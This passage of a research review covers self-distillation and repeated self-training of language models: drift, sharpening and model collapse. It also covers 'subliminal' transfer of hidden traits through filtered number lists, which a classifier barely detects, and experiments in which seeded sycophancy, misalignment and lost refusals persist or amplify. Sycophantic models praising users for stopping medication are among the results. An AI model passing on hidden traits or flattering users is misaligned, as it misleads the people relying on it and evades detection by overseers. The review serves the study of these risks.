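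*Learning from Own Solutions* (Shan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) identifies another fault in the target. A problem may have several correct solutions that take different routes, each producing a different teacher, and a student trained towards a different solution each time ends up fitting the average of these teachers. If a teacher with an algebraic solution gives algebra a probability of 0.9 at the first step and one with a geometric solution gives it 0.1, the average is 0.5. This is harmless at the first step, since the student can still choose one route and follow it, but it does harm if the geometric teacher keeps pulling the student away from algebra halfway through.

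Five versions of self-distillation built in this way did worse than GRPO. Shan and colleagues got better results when the right-or-wrong verdict set the direction of each update and the difference between teacher and student set only its size at each token. Average accuracy was 8.1% higher than with GRPO. This fits the other evidence that solutions and feedback are more useful for locating the important tokens than for supplying tokens to imitate.

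### Sorting the methods by what enters

Outside information clearly explains the largest gain, which was on 2025 news, and SDPO's gains on practised problems. It does not explain OPSD's results, because removing the solution made little difference. It also does not readily explain the Apple result, because a problem statement may include a few sample inputs and outputs but does not contain a working program. A direct test would repeat the Apple procedure with the same sampling settings on prompts unrelated to programming. If programming scores still rose, the choice of problems could not be the cause.

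A student can also learn things from the teacher's context that nobody intended to teach. Shenfeld and colleagues found that students sometimes began answers with "Based on the text..." when there was no text. This slip is harmless, but a student could pick up a teacher's deference to a misleading cue in the same way. They suppressed the phrase by ignoring the first few tokens of each answer during training, which they describe as a stopgap.

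The table arranges the main methods by the most informative thing that enters from outside.

| What enters | Method | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | Born-again image classifiers, which reuse the teacher's training images | +0.8 to +1.3 points on CIFAR-100 |
| Nothing new | OLMo-2 models trained on their own text | No improvement |
| Prompts only | Apple's simple self-distillation | +2.1 to +12.9 points on LiveCodeBench v6 |
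| Prompts only | Majority vote as the reward | Early gains close to those from true answers, then collapse |
| Prompts only | OPSD without a solution, tested by Adhinarta and colleagues | 63.1% to 65.3% with thinking on, 19.3% to 44.6% with thinking off |
| An instruction | Request to be concise, described by Kim and colleagues | Answers 57% to 59% shorter |
| Feedback | SDPO, by Hübotter and colleagues | 27.9% to 48.8% on practised problems; −0.5 to −9.9 points on new ones in the reproduction |
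| Correct answers | OPSD, by Zhao and colleagues | +2.4 to +6.3 points at the best checkpoint |
| Correct answers | SDFT, by Shenfeld and colleagues | 0% to 89% on facts from 2025 |
| Correct answers | Reversed signal with GRPO, by Shen and colleagues | +2.1 to +11.5 points over GRPO alone |

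## What each mechanism does to a behaviour over many rounds

Repeated self-training can keep, amplify or erase a behaviour that nobody is scoring, depending on how the procedure departs from exact copying. Simple models, in which a response either shows the behaviour or doesn't, predict the effect of each mechanism. Real networks share parameters between behaviours, so these predictions indicate which way a behaviour will change and how quickly the change compounds, but not what a particular model will do.

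### Exact copying from a limited sample

A model that trains on its own unfiltered samples doesn't change on average, but each round uses a finite number of samples, so chance can shift its behaviour. Suppose a model refuses 10% of borderline requests, and each new model refuses at exactly the rate found in 1,000 responses from the previous one. If the first 1,000 responses happen to include 108 refusals, the next model refuses 10.8% of the time, and the following round starts from that rate. *Structural Drift* (Crutchfield and Whalen, 2012) compares such a chain to flipping a biased coin many times, estimating its bias from the results, and then flipping a coin with the estimated bias.

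Biologists call this process genetic drift. If the current frequency is p, a round leaves the expected frequency at p and adds a variance of p(1 − p)/n. Drift ends only at 0% or 100%, because the next model then trains on either no refusals or only refusals. The expected frequency stays at 10% throughout, so the behaviour becomes universal with probability 0.1 and disappears with probability 0.9. In *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024) proved the same result for a simple language model, where the probability that a particular token ends up as the only one left equals that token's original probability.

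The sample size sets the speed. For large n, Ferretti and Ribeca (2023), in *Allelic Entropy and Times until Loss or Fixation of Neutral Polymorphisms*, give the average number of rounds until the behaviour is either lost or universal as

−2n [p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)],

which is about 0.65n for a behaviour that starts at 10%. The table gives the standard deviation of its frequency, in percentage points, after one round and after ten.

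| Samples per round | After one round | After ten rounds | Average rounds until 0% or 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0 | 9.3 | 65 |
| 1,000 | 0.9 | 3.0 | 650 |
| 10,000 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 6,500 |

Only responses that could have shown the behaviour count towards n. If 100 of 10,000 prompts are borderline requests, refusals drift at the speed in the first row. Rare behaviours can vanish in a single round. A behaviour that appears in 0.1% of responses has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of 1,000. The next round's training data would then contain no example of it, although it could return, because a neural network never gives a response a probability of exactly zero.

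Responses generated with the same random numbers also amount to fewer independent samples. In *Break Step*, Liu and Han (2026) found this problem in vLLM, a program that many researchers use to run language models. When a user sets one random seed for a batch, every request in the batch gets the same random draws, and reusing the seed repeats them in the next round. With a shared seed, the share of unique four-word sequences in StableLM-2-1.6B's output fell from 98% to 15% in three rounds, but it stayed above 99% when each request had its own seed. In their simplified model, the variance of a rare phrase's frequency is about a thousand times what 2,100 independent samples would give, even if the shared seed changes every round. Some reports of rapid collapse may therefore reflect a seeding mistake that is easy to fix. With separate seeds, five of the eight models drifted slowly, while the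 other three became incoherent within three rounds even though their diversity scores stayed high.

### Sharpening and sampling settings

Sharpening moves a behaviour's frequency in the same direction every round. Suppose each round squares the odds of a behaviour, as sampling at a temperature of 0.5 does for a choice between two tokens. A behaviour at 60% has odds of 1.5, which become 2.25, 5.1 and 25.6 over three rounds, so its frequency rises to 69%, 84% and 96%. A behaviour at 10% falls to about 1% in one round and 0.02% in two. Drawing more samples doesn't prevent this, because the change is not due to chance.

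This arithmetic applies to single responses, and can fail for a behaviour that has many wordings. Suppose a model refuses 60% of the time, using 60 different wordings with a probability of 1% each, and complies 40% of the time, always in the same words. Squaring the probabilities of whole responses gives each refusal a weight of 0.0001, or 0.006 in total, while the compliant response gets 0.16. After rescaling, refusals fall from 60% to under 4%. In general,

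new odds = (old odds)² × c(A) / c(B),

where c(A) is the chance that two responses showing behaviour A are identical, and c(B) is the same for the alternative. Sharpening by likelihood therefore favours behaviours with standard wordings.

Other kinds of sharpening group the wordings differently. A majority vote over final answers ignores wording, so it favours the answer that is most common across all wordings. Temperature acts on one token at a time, so if the first token determines whether the model refuses, a temperature of 0.5 squares the total odds of refusal, regardless of how many wordings follow. But if refusals can begin with several different tokens, their probability is again split, this time among those tokens.

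High temperatures do the opposite of sharpening. In a two-token choice, a temperature of 2 replaces the odds with their square root, so a 10% behaviour rises to 25%, 37% and then 43% over three rounds. Truncation can remove a minority option in a single round. With a top-p of 0.8, a token at 90% meets the threshold by itself, so an alternative at 10% is removed. If the split is 60–40, both options remain and their probabilities don't change.

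### Shrinkage, extra context and filters

Regularisation removes patterns that have little support in the data, as in the ridge example. A valuable warning that few prompts call for would therefore fade as fast as an equally rare prejudice. Such rare patterns mostly survive when the student starts as a copy of its teacher.

If each student starts from a new random seed and combines its own features with its teacher's, a quirk found only in one teacher should fade over the rounds, while habits that every network learns from the same data should remain. For example, a student that takes half its tendencies from its teacher would have the teacher's quirk at half strength.

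A teacher with privileged context trains the student towards the behaviour that context produces. Suppose an instruction doubles the odds of a behaviour, and each student becomes the next teacher with the same instruction. A behaviour at 10% then rises to 18%, 31% and 47% over three rounds. If the teacher instead keeps the base model's parameters, the rise stops at 18%. The effect may weaken once the model already follows the instruction. The same calculation applies to side effects, such as the loss of "wait" and "maybe" in students whose teachers had seen a solution.

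Filters can also change behaviours they weren't designed to select for. Suppose a correctness filter accepts 80% of responses that flatter the user and 60% of those that don't, perhaps because the model flatters more when the question is easy. Each round multiplies the odds of flattery by 4/3, so the share of responses that flatter rises from 10% to 21% after three rounds and 66% after ten.

The table compares the predictions after three rounds. For exact copying, the ± figure is one standard deviation in percentage points.

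| What each round does | Behaviour that starts at 10% | Behaviour that starts at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Copies 1,000 samples | 10% ± 1.6 | 60% ± 2.7 |
| Squares the odds | almost 0% | 96% |
| Takes the square root of the odds | 43% | 51% |
| Truncates at a top-p of 0.8 | 0% | 60% |
| Adds a context that doubles the odds | 47% | 92% |
| Applies the correctness filter | 21% | 78% |

### Model collapse and the effect of real data

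The best-known evidence on repeated training concerns model collapse, in which models get worse as each trains on the previous one's outputs. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) describe an early stage, when rare events disappear, and a late stage, when the outputs have little variety and no longer resemble the original data. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model, on Wikipedia text, then fine-tuned each successor on the previous model's outputs. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, started at 34 and rose by 20 to 28 points when they kept none of the original text. When they kept 10% of it, performance fell only slightly. They generated the text with beam search, which looks for likely continuations, so the experiment probably combined drift with sharpening.

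The drift model shows why a little original data helps so much. If original examples make up a tenth of every training set, and each round adds 1,000 samples, the frequency of a 10% behaviour settles into a standard deviation of about two points and never reaches 0% or 100%. Keeping all earlier data works even better. If training starts with 1,000 original examples and each round adds 1,000 samples, the standard deviation stays below 0.8 points however many rounds follow. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) proves a similar result for linear regression: the error stays bounded if data accumulate but grows without limit if each round replaces the earlier data. Seddik and colleagues found that a small transformer trained on Shakespeare drifted steadily when retrained only on its own text but remained stable when they mixed in the original text.

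Researchers still disagree about how much real data is enough, partly because they define collapse differently. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving. The model's error can still be bounded, since a model can stop improving without getting steadily worse. *Position* (2025) points out that the share of real data falls towards zero when synthetic data accumulate, so avoiding unbounded error doesn't require a fixed minimum share of real data.

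Original data are much less effective against a systematic push. If half of every training set is original and the other half comes from a model whose odds have been squared, a behaviour that appears in 60% of the original data settles at 75%, and one that appears in 10% settles at about 5%. Original data also help only if they contain the behaviour. Mixing ordinary web text into a chatbot's training would pull its refusal rate towards the rate on the web, not the rate its developers chose.

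### Drift and selection in text

*Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, April 2026) extended the theory to a shared body of text that models both learn from and add to. The models predict each word from the few words before it. Without selection, a word's frequency drifts as in the coin example, though replacing only half the text in each round cuts the variance to a quarter. Rare phrases usually disappear before the words in them do. The models then have to rely on shorter contexts, and their writing becomes more generic.

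The effect of selection depends on what it rewards. Riis proves that when models' outputs are published without filtering, any stable body of text contains only patterns that a short-context model can reproduce. A selection rule that requires longer-range structure can preserve it indefinitely. In an illustration using Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction, a filter that favoured continuations the model could sustain kept more of the long contexts in use, but made the text more repetitive. The theory gives no reason to expect a filter to protect qualities it doesn't reward.

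Experiments with neural networks show changes that drift alone doesn't explain. *Richness Is Not Evenness* (Srivastava, 2026) trained GPT-2 on its own text for nine rounds at various temperatures. At 0.7, the model came to use fewer different words and the most common ones became more dominant, while at 1.25 both measures moved in the opposite direction. At a temperature of 1 without truncation, which is closest to exact copying, the final model used 24% fewer different words in a text of 13,000 words, but its most common words were less dominant than before. Drift should remove rare words, but it should also concentrate probability on average, so something else must have spread probability among the common words.

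Liu (2026), in *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language — It Restructures It*, tracked 17 stylistic features that nobody had selected for. After ten rounds at a temperature of 0.9 with truncation, GPT-2 used connectives such as "however" 126% more often, hedges such as "perhaps" 44% more often, and question marks 92% less often. Across five models, a feature's initial frequency only weakly predicted what happened to it (a rank correlation of 0.23). The number of nested grammatical relations that a feature requires had a stronger correlation, 0.54. But connectives and exclamation marks both require none, and GPT-2 used exclamation marks 99% less often even as its use of connectives rose.

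### Self-distilled diffusion language models

*Sampler Drift and Learning Error in Self-Distilled Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Han, preprint, 1 December 2026) studies a case in which repeated training changes a model even if every student learns perfectly. Masked diffusion language models start with a row of blanks and fill in several at a time, choosing each token in a step independently of the others. This can break the connection between tokens, and Han shows how it can make a rare behaviour common in one round. Suppose two binary tokens are each equally likely to be 0 or 1 but agree 99% of the time, and the model does something unusual only when they differ. If it fills in both at once, they differ half the time, so the unusual behaviour rises from 1% to 50%.

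Han then trained two larger models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, for four rounds on their own answers to 2,000 school mathematics problems. When the models filled in blanks in random order, the average position of the first end-of-answer token moved from 199 to 47 in LLaDA and from 170 to 53 in Dream, although text continued after it. In LLaDA's first round, imperfect learning accounted for about 52 tokens of the shift and the sampler for about 48. The token still moved to position 61 when half of the training data consisted of answers that the base model had written one token at a time.

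The usual method fills in the blanks where the model is most confident. It made answers more alike, as expected from sharpening, and LLaDA's accuracy fell from 61% to 50%. Training only on correct answers raised accuracy to 65% but made the answers even more alike.

With random order, the same filter raised LLaDA's accuracy from 13.5% to 21.7%, but the end marker still moved to position 48. The filter checked the last number in the whole output, which almost always came after the marker, so an answer that ended too early could still pass.

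## How traits pass through data that does not mention them

In the simple models of drift and selection, a behaviour becomes more or less common depending on how often the training examples show it. But a student can also pick up a trait from examples that never show it. Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. A typical experiment has four steps:

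1. Researchers give a model a system prompt (an instruction that comes before the conversation) such as "You love cats." The model with this prompt is the teacher.
2. The teacher continues thousands of short lists of numbers. The researchers discard any answer that contains anything else.
3. They fine-tune a student on the lists. The student starts as a copy of the same model, without the prompt.
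4. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained a copy of Qwen2.5-7B on about 25,800 such lists, and the trained model named the cat 87% of the time.

The effect is strongest when teacher and student start from the same weights. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) measured this with versions of Pythia-160M, a small language model, by counting how often a student gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any control student did. The controls had trained on numbers from an unbiased model.

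| What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| The same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Random starting weights, but not the order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| The order of pretraining data, but not the starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Shared weights are therefore not strictly necessary, but without them the effect is rare and usually small.

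A language model that trains on its own outputs meets the shared-weights condition by construction. If the teacher and student are identical, there is no difference to pass on. But giving the teacher a privileged context makes it different from the student, and so does an earlier round of training if the next student starts again from the base model. Born-again networks don't meet the condition, because each student starts from a new random seed.

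### The first-order argument

Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the shared starting weights by a small change δ. On the training inputs, its outputs then differ from the student's by about Jδ, where J is the Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes per unit of change in each weight. If the student minimises the squared difference between the outputs, a training step of size η moves its weights by

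ηJᵀJδ.

The inner product of this step with δ is η‖Jδ‖², which is never negative. A small enough step therefore doesn't move the student's weights away from the teacher's, whatever the inputs are. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (Madl, 2026) gives the corresponding formula for soft labels, where the inner product is also never negative.

A student whose weights move closer to the teacher's doesn't necessarily behave more like the teacher. Suppose a model has two weights, and the teacher's differ from the student's by δ = (3, 1). On the training input, the output rises by 1 for each unit of the first weight and by 2 for each unit of the second, so the teacher's output is 3 + 2 = 5 higher than the student's. With a learning rate of η = 0.1, the student moves by (0.5, 1), and its squared distance from the teacher falls from 10 to 6.25. But if the strength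 of a trait is the first weight minus the second, it has risen by 2 in the teacher and fallen by 0.5 in the student.

The argument extends to behaviour if the teacher acquired its trait in a single small gradient step. In that case, δ points in the direction that strengthens the trait fastest, so a small student step that has a positive inner product with δ also strengthens it. But real teachers usually train for many steps, and a teacher that only has a system prompt hasn't changed its weights at all. The argument also doesn't cover large steps. In the example, any η above 0.4 takes the student further from the teacher.

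Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested what happens over many steps. They used a small image network with ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to classify digits. The student started from the same weights and learned only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. It still classified 55% of real digits correctly, where guessing would give 10%. (Students of untrained random teachers, by contrast, gained nothing from noise.)

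The student's training updates were almost unrelated to the direction that would have improved its digit classification. The cosine between the two averaged 0.0075, but it was positive on 78% of steps. When Kitkana and Arora removed the part of each update that helped with digits, accuracy fell to 10%, although the student matched the extra outputs as well as before. A very weak alignment can therefore add up to a large effect over many steps.

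*Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*, by Chauhan and Shah (2026), shows where the argument fails in a similar network. With a learning rate of 0.001, the teacher classified 96% of digits correctly and its student 50%. With a rate of 0.01, the teacher still reached 95%, but the student did no better than chance. The extra outputs contained nearly as much information about the digits as at the lower rate, but the teacher had moved too far from the shared starting point for the student to use that information.

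### A reproduction with numbers and chess

The main early experiments used OpenAI models that researchers can no longer fine-tune. In September, *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) repeated the animal experiment on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma3-4B and added a third model, Ministral 8B.

Each teacher's system prompt gave it a preference for one of ten animals, or for a particular actor or politician. The teachers continued either lists of numbers or chess games that began with real openings. The filters checked the format of the answers but not whether the chess moves were legal. The researchers then fine-tuned students on 10,000 answers per teacher, using five random seeds. Control students trained on answers from the same model without the system prompt, so any effect of training on numbers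 or chess would appear in both groups.

Qwen students trained on number lists named their teacher's favorite animal more often than the controls did if it was the eagle, panda or phoenix, but less often if it was the dog, elephant or tiger. Preferences for politicians transferred more strongly than preferences for animals, but the difference between actors and animals was not statistically significant. In the most extreme case, Qwen students mentioned Trump in 78% of answers, compared with 0.06% for the controls.

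Chess moves also transmitted preferences, but less strongly than numbers, especially in Qwen. The effect was weaker in Gemma, and Ministral showed almost none for any trait or task.

The training also had side effects. Qwen's students gave a valid answer to the animal questions only about half the time, compared with 99% for the controls. They refused questions about politicians less often.

Van der Weijden and colleagues found that preferences transferred more strongly when the numbers had two digits instead of three, and more strongly still when they had one. They had expected shorter numbers to leave less room for a hidden signal. They also trained a simple classifier to distinguish number lists written by a teacher model with a preference for pandas from ordinary lists, and it did barely better than chance.

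### Drift along a trait direction

A signal that is almost undetectable in one list can be unmistakable across ten thousand. Suppose the system prompt raises the share of lists with some feature from 10% to 12%. The average list provides only 0.0021 nats of evidence that the teacher had the prompt, but 10,000 lists provide 21 nats, or odds of about a billion to one.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, base their explanation on this evidence. They define the preference gap of a response r as

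G(r) = log P(r | biased prompt) − log P(r | neutral prompt).

The average gap over the teacher's responses equals the KL divergence between its outputs with and without the bias, so it is positive whenever the prompt changes the outputs. In their account, training on these responses moves the student along a trait direction, the direction in which the biased prompt shifts the model's log-probabilities.

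At the start of training, a response's gap only weakly predicted the effect of training on it for one step (correlations of 0.05 to 0.27). Over 200 steps, the average gap of the training data predicted the student's drift much better (0.77 to 0.85). Liu and colleagues then penalised movement along the trait direction. In Qwen, this cut the preference for owls from 31% to 2%. In students of a malicious teacher, it cut malicious answers from 30% to 6%. But drift doesn't always match behaviour. Llama students of tiger-loving teachers drifted as far on average as some Qwen students that acquired a preference, yet they almost never named tigers.

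The strongest causal evidence for a trait direction comes from Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. A steering vector is a fixed set of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activations to change its behaviour. They computed one by averaging how the trait prompt changed the activations. Almost nothing transferred when they removed this vector from the teacher as it wrote the training numbers, but the trait did transfer when they used the vector instead of the prompt. The students had learned a similar vector, and cancelling it removed more than half of their new preference.

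The vectors also helped predict which traits would transfer. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, adding the vector directly to Qwen didn't make it prefer the animal, and training on numbers didn't either.

### Accidental connections and special tokens

A cat-loving teacher might write more nines because people say that cats have nine lives, or the link between cats and certain numbers might be an accident of the model's weights. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) tested these explanations by adding random noise to a model's weights and using the noisy copy as both teacher and student. If transfer depended on meaningful associations, the noise should have weakened it. Instead, transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama. This favours the accidental explanation, though the noise could also have made the students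 easier to influence in other ways.

This result is compatible with a trait direction. Adding a cat vector to a model makes it talk about cats and also shifts its choice of numbers in arbitrary ways. Filtering removes the mentions of cats but leaves the shifted numbers. A student with the same weights can reproduce those numbers by learning the vector, which also makes it prefer cats. There is no reason to expect the same vector to produce those numbers in another model, which is how Blank and colleagues explain the weak transfer between models.

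The two groups disagree about what the students learn. Hadley and Gultepe found a matching vector in students whose teachers had been steered with one, but not in students of prompted teachers. Their vectors came from prompts such as "Tell me about cats", which may represent the topic rather than a love of it. But they also failed when they trained a steering vector directly on a prompted teacher's numbers, so a single vector may not explain every case.

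Other explanations focus on particular tokens. Zur and colleagues proposed that some numbers are entangled with animals, so that raising the probability of "owl" also raises that of "087". Schrodi and colleagues then found that transfer still occurred without the entangled tokens. They traced it to "divergence tokens", where teachers with different preferences would continue a list differently. The effect disappeared when training ignored those tokens. This is good evidence about where the signal is, but it doesn't explain how learning a few numbers changes a student's favourite animal.

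The signal doesn't always depend on the order of the numbers. Tang and colleagues replaced every number in a teacher's lists with a random draw that matched only how often the teacher put each number first. These lists retained 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models.

Madl argues that the route by which a trait passes from teacher to student depends on the trait. In his experiments, students learned from a teacher's soft labels with the target word removed. A preference for a named entity still reached the student through words with similar output weights, and changing the entity's output weights to remove that similarity stopped the transfer. Sycophancy passed mainly through the network's internal layers, and the same kind of intervention didn't stop it.

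### Related traits

A student may acquire a different trait from the one its teacher had. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) trained students on data from teachers that loved one of 30 colours, 30 animals or 30 cities. They measured how much each student's log-probability rose for all 30 answers in the category. Training on data from a teacher that loved emerald, for instance, could raise the student's log-probability for "green" more than for "emerald".

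Across 900 combinations of teacher and training setup, the teacher's trait gained more than all 29 other answers in 25% of cases, compared with about 3% if the order were random. In the remaining 678 combinations, some other answer gained more. In all 30 setups, answers in the same group as the teacher's trait, such as other shades of red, also gained more on average than answers from other groups, after a correction for differences between teachers and between answers.

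The probabilities of related answers rise together at first, and then the answers compete for probability. When the teacher favored vermilion, the student's probabilities for red, crimson, scarlet and vermilion rose by similar amounts over the first 50 steps. By the end, the log-probability of "red" had risen by 10.9 nats and that of "vermilion" by only 0.2, so a test of vermilion alone would have detected almost no change.

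Zhao and Zhong also compared how well the explanations predicted the whole pattern of transfer. The effect of adding the teacher's prompt vector to the model correlated with the pattern at 0.35 to 0.81. Overall shifts in the teacher's choice of numbers or symbols correlated at 0.28 to 0.72, and measures based on entangled tokens at only −0.13 to 0.44. These results are correlational, but they support an explanation based on a broad change in the model more than one based on a few special tokens.

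The change can extend beyond answers to direct questions. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) used trained students to process an image generator's text prompts. The generator then drew the student's preferred animal more often, but preferences for colours and styles had no such effect.

### How brittle the effect is

Most of these experiments use LoRA, which freezes a model's weights and trains a small correction to each weight matrix. The rank of the correction limits how many independent directions it can use. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when training updated all the weights.

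Feng and colleagues traced the first finding to using one learning rate for every rank. Low ranks need higher rates, and when the researchers tuned the rate for each rank, transfer was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily as the rank rose. The second finding depended on the amount of data. When they trained all the weights on 25,800 lists, the student named the cat only 3% of the time, but the preference transferred strongly with 500,000 lists. Repeating 10,000 lists 40 times didn't have the same effect as adding new ones.

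Penalising large weight changes also strengthened transfer. Feng and colleagues suggest that a shared preference is a simpler way to fit the lists than memorising each one, so regularisation favours it. This fits the noise view, except that an unwanted bias also survives the filtering. Feng and colleagues chose the learning rates that gave the strongest transfer, so their figures show how strong transfer can be rather than its typical strength. Van der Weijden and colleagues used only one rank and learning rate, so Ministral might be susceptible under other settings.

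The evidence that trait transfer depends on the system prompt is harder to dismiss. Nief and colleagues trained Qwen students on numbers generated by a teacher that favored wolves, using one system prompt for training and another for testing. The table shows how often the rank-8 students named the wolf.

| Prompt during training | Tested with Qwen's default prompt | Tested with no prompt | Tested with a ChatGPT prompt |
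|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default prompt | 20.8% | 12.9% | 18.8% |
| No prompt | 1.6% | 19.9% | 18.0% |
| ChatGPT prompt | 0.9% | 13.0% | 97.9% |

The matching prompt gave the highest rate in every row. A test with a different prompt could therefore miss a preference that appears almost every time with the matching one.

More complex ideas seem harder to transmit. In *Subliminal Steering* (2026), prompted teachers passed on a simple preference in only one of four models, and a phrase such as "AI is superior to humans" did not transfer. But a broad tendency did transfer in Liu and colleagues' work, where Qwen's students gave malicious answers. Results on whether paraphrasing the data prevents transfer also conflict. Hadley and Gultepe cite evidence that it destroys the signal, while *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work in which transfer survived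 faithful paraphrases.

### When the student writes the training text

Tang and colleagues also tested on-policy distillation, using teachers they had fine-tuned to favour an animal. They screened the students' text for words related to the animal, but the preference still transferred. A few hundred distinct texts, each used many times, produced about 90% as much transfer as 20,000 did. Transfer was not consistently stronger when the student and teacher shared a model, unlike in the experiments with number lists.

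The teacher's probabilities explain much of this. Even if the word "bear" never appears in a text, the soft labels include its probability at every position. In a version that used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens at each position, removing the names of animals from the loss greatly reduced transfer, though some remained when the teacher and student came from the same model. Privileged-context methods also train a student on a teacher's probabilities, but Feng and colleagues note that nobody yet knows whether their findings about regularisation apply to on-policy self-distillation.

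A trait may also pass to a student without the teacher's probabilities. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) trained students with GRPO on their own outputs, using only scores from a judge model that had a hidden trait. The trait passed to the student in 17 of the 48 designs they tested, including some in which the student wrote only numbers.

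## Experiments on whether values survive self-training

Two studies trained language models on their own outputs over many rounds and tracked what happened to their values. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, May 2026) reported that traits usually persisted or faded. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, October 2026) reported that models could lose nearly all their refusals after training on answers that were safe at the start. The procedures differ in several ways, and smaller experiments in each paper help show which differences matter.

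### Seven seeded traits

Roe and colleagues tested whether self-training is idempotent, meaning that repeating it changes nothing further. They first gave a model a trait by fine-tuning it on a small set of examples. They used seven traits: superstitious optimism, a mystical and effusive tone they call "bliss", hopelessness, sycophancy, misanthropy, pessimism about Nvidia's shares, and a general misalignment that comes from training on reckless financial advice.

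The seeded model then answered open-ended questions about work, health and everyday dilemmas. A fresh copy of the initial model trained on those answers, then wrote the answers used to train the next copy. Because every cycle restarted from the initial weights, a trait could survive only through the text. GPT-4o-mini scored each model's answers to 12 test questions for trait strength and coherence, both on a scale from 1 to 100. The researchers counted a run as amplification if the trait score in any cycle from the fourth onwards was at least 15 points above the seeded model's. Runs that started near the top of the scale therefore had little room to qualify.

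Amplification was rare and depended on small details of the setup. Superstitious optimism grew when the researchers used 24 seed examples and 30 or 40 answers per cycle, but with 26 seed examples it had almost disappeared by the sixth cycle. Larger samples made traits more stable. Bliss stayed roughly level with 250 or 1,000 answers per cycle, and in some runs it lasted for at least 20 cycles without growing.

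The researchers also had models write free-form documents instead of answers, to imitate on a small scale pretraining on web text written by earlier models. Only 12 of these 270 runs amplified a trait, which was bliss in five runs, pessimism about Nvidia in five and misalignment in two. In Qwen3-32B, bliss and misalignment grew in some runs with 30 documents per cycle, but persisted or faded with 50.

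When the researchers repeated amplifying chat runs with new random seeds, the trait was amplified again in 43 of 170 repeats that kept the original seeded model, but in only 1 of 170 that retrained it. The second figure makes amplification look less repeatable than it is, because a retrained model often failed to acquire the trait at all, which left nothing to amplify. For hopelessness, acquisition depended heavily on the number of seed examples, with 14 producing a trait score just above 5, 16 a score above 40, and 18 a score above 80. With the original seeded model, hopelessness grew again in 20 of 30 repeats, while superstitious optimism grew again in none of 20.

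Strong amplification usually made the text worse. The most optimistic model mostly repeated lucky emojis, and the hopeless ones got stuck repeating apologies. Roe and colleagues call this a natural deterrent, but it isn't dependable, because their sycophantic models stayed fluent while praising users for dangerous decisions, such as stopping their medication.

### Why a seeded trait fades

*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) describes a proof by Ren and colleagues that repeated self-training steadily amplifies a model's prior biases, provided the model learns roughly as a Bayesian reasoner would. This earlier result seems to predict the opposite of what Roe and colleagues found, but a seeded trait is not one of the initial model's biases, and each restart brings those biases back.

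A simple Bayesian learner shows the effect. Let p₀ be how often the initial model shows a trait and p how often the trait appears in n training examples. If the initial weights count for as much as m examples, the trained model shows the trait at the rate

(m p₀ + n p) / (m + n).

Each cycle therefore multiplies the difference from the initial model by n/(m + n). Suppose the initial model never shows the trait, the seeded model shows it 80% of the time, and m is 10. With 30 examples per cycle, the rate falls to 14% after six cycles. With 1,000, it is still 66% after twenty. These rates match the finding that traits fade with small samples and persist with large ones, but they don't explain the rare cases in which a trait grew.

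On this account, restarting returns a model to whatever values its initial weights contain. This is reassuring if developers fear a bad trait that entered later, but less so if they added a good trait by fine-tuning and expect it to survive many generations, because that trait may fade too.

### Preference training

Traits grew much more reliably with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt. One answer in each pair is labelled as chosen and the other as rejected. The loss for a pair is

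−log σ(β [log π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺) − log π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻)]),

where y⁺ is the chosen answer, y⁻ the rejected one, π the model in training, π_ref the model at the start of the cycle, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). A larger β keeps the model closer to where it started.

In the main experiment, Roe and colleagues always took the chosen answer from the latest model and the rejected one from the initial model, without anyone judging the answers, to imitate users who consistently prefer the newest version. Each cycle continued from the previous cycle's weights. In Qwen3-4B-Instruct, superstitious optimism and bliss grew strongly across a wide range of settings and reached an extreme in some runs. Misanthropy grew moderately and misalignment very little. The answers mostly remained coherent, although sentences became much shorter.

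When every cycle restarted from the initial weights, the traits mostly stopped growing. The one exception used a constant learning rate and a large dataset per cycle, and even there the scores levelled off after the second cycle.

The loss explains why carrying weights over matters here. With unlimited pairs and a flexible enough model, it is lowest when

π_new(y) ∝ π_ref(y) [π_latest(y) / π_initial(y)]^(1/β).

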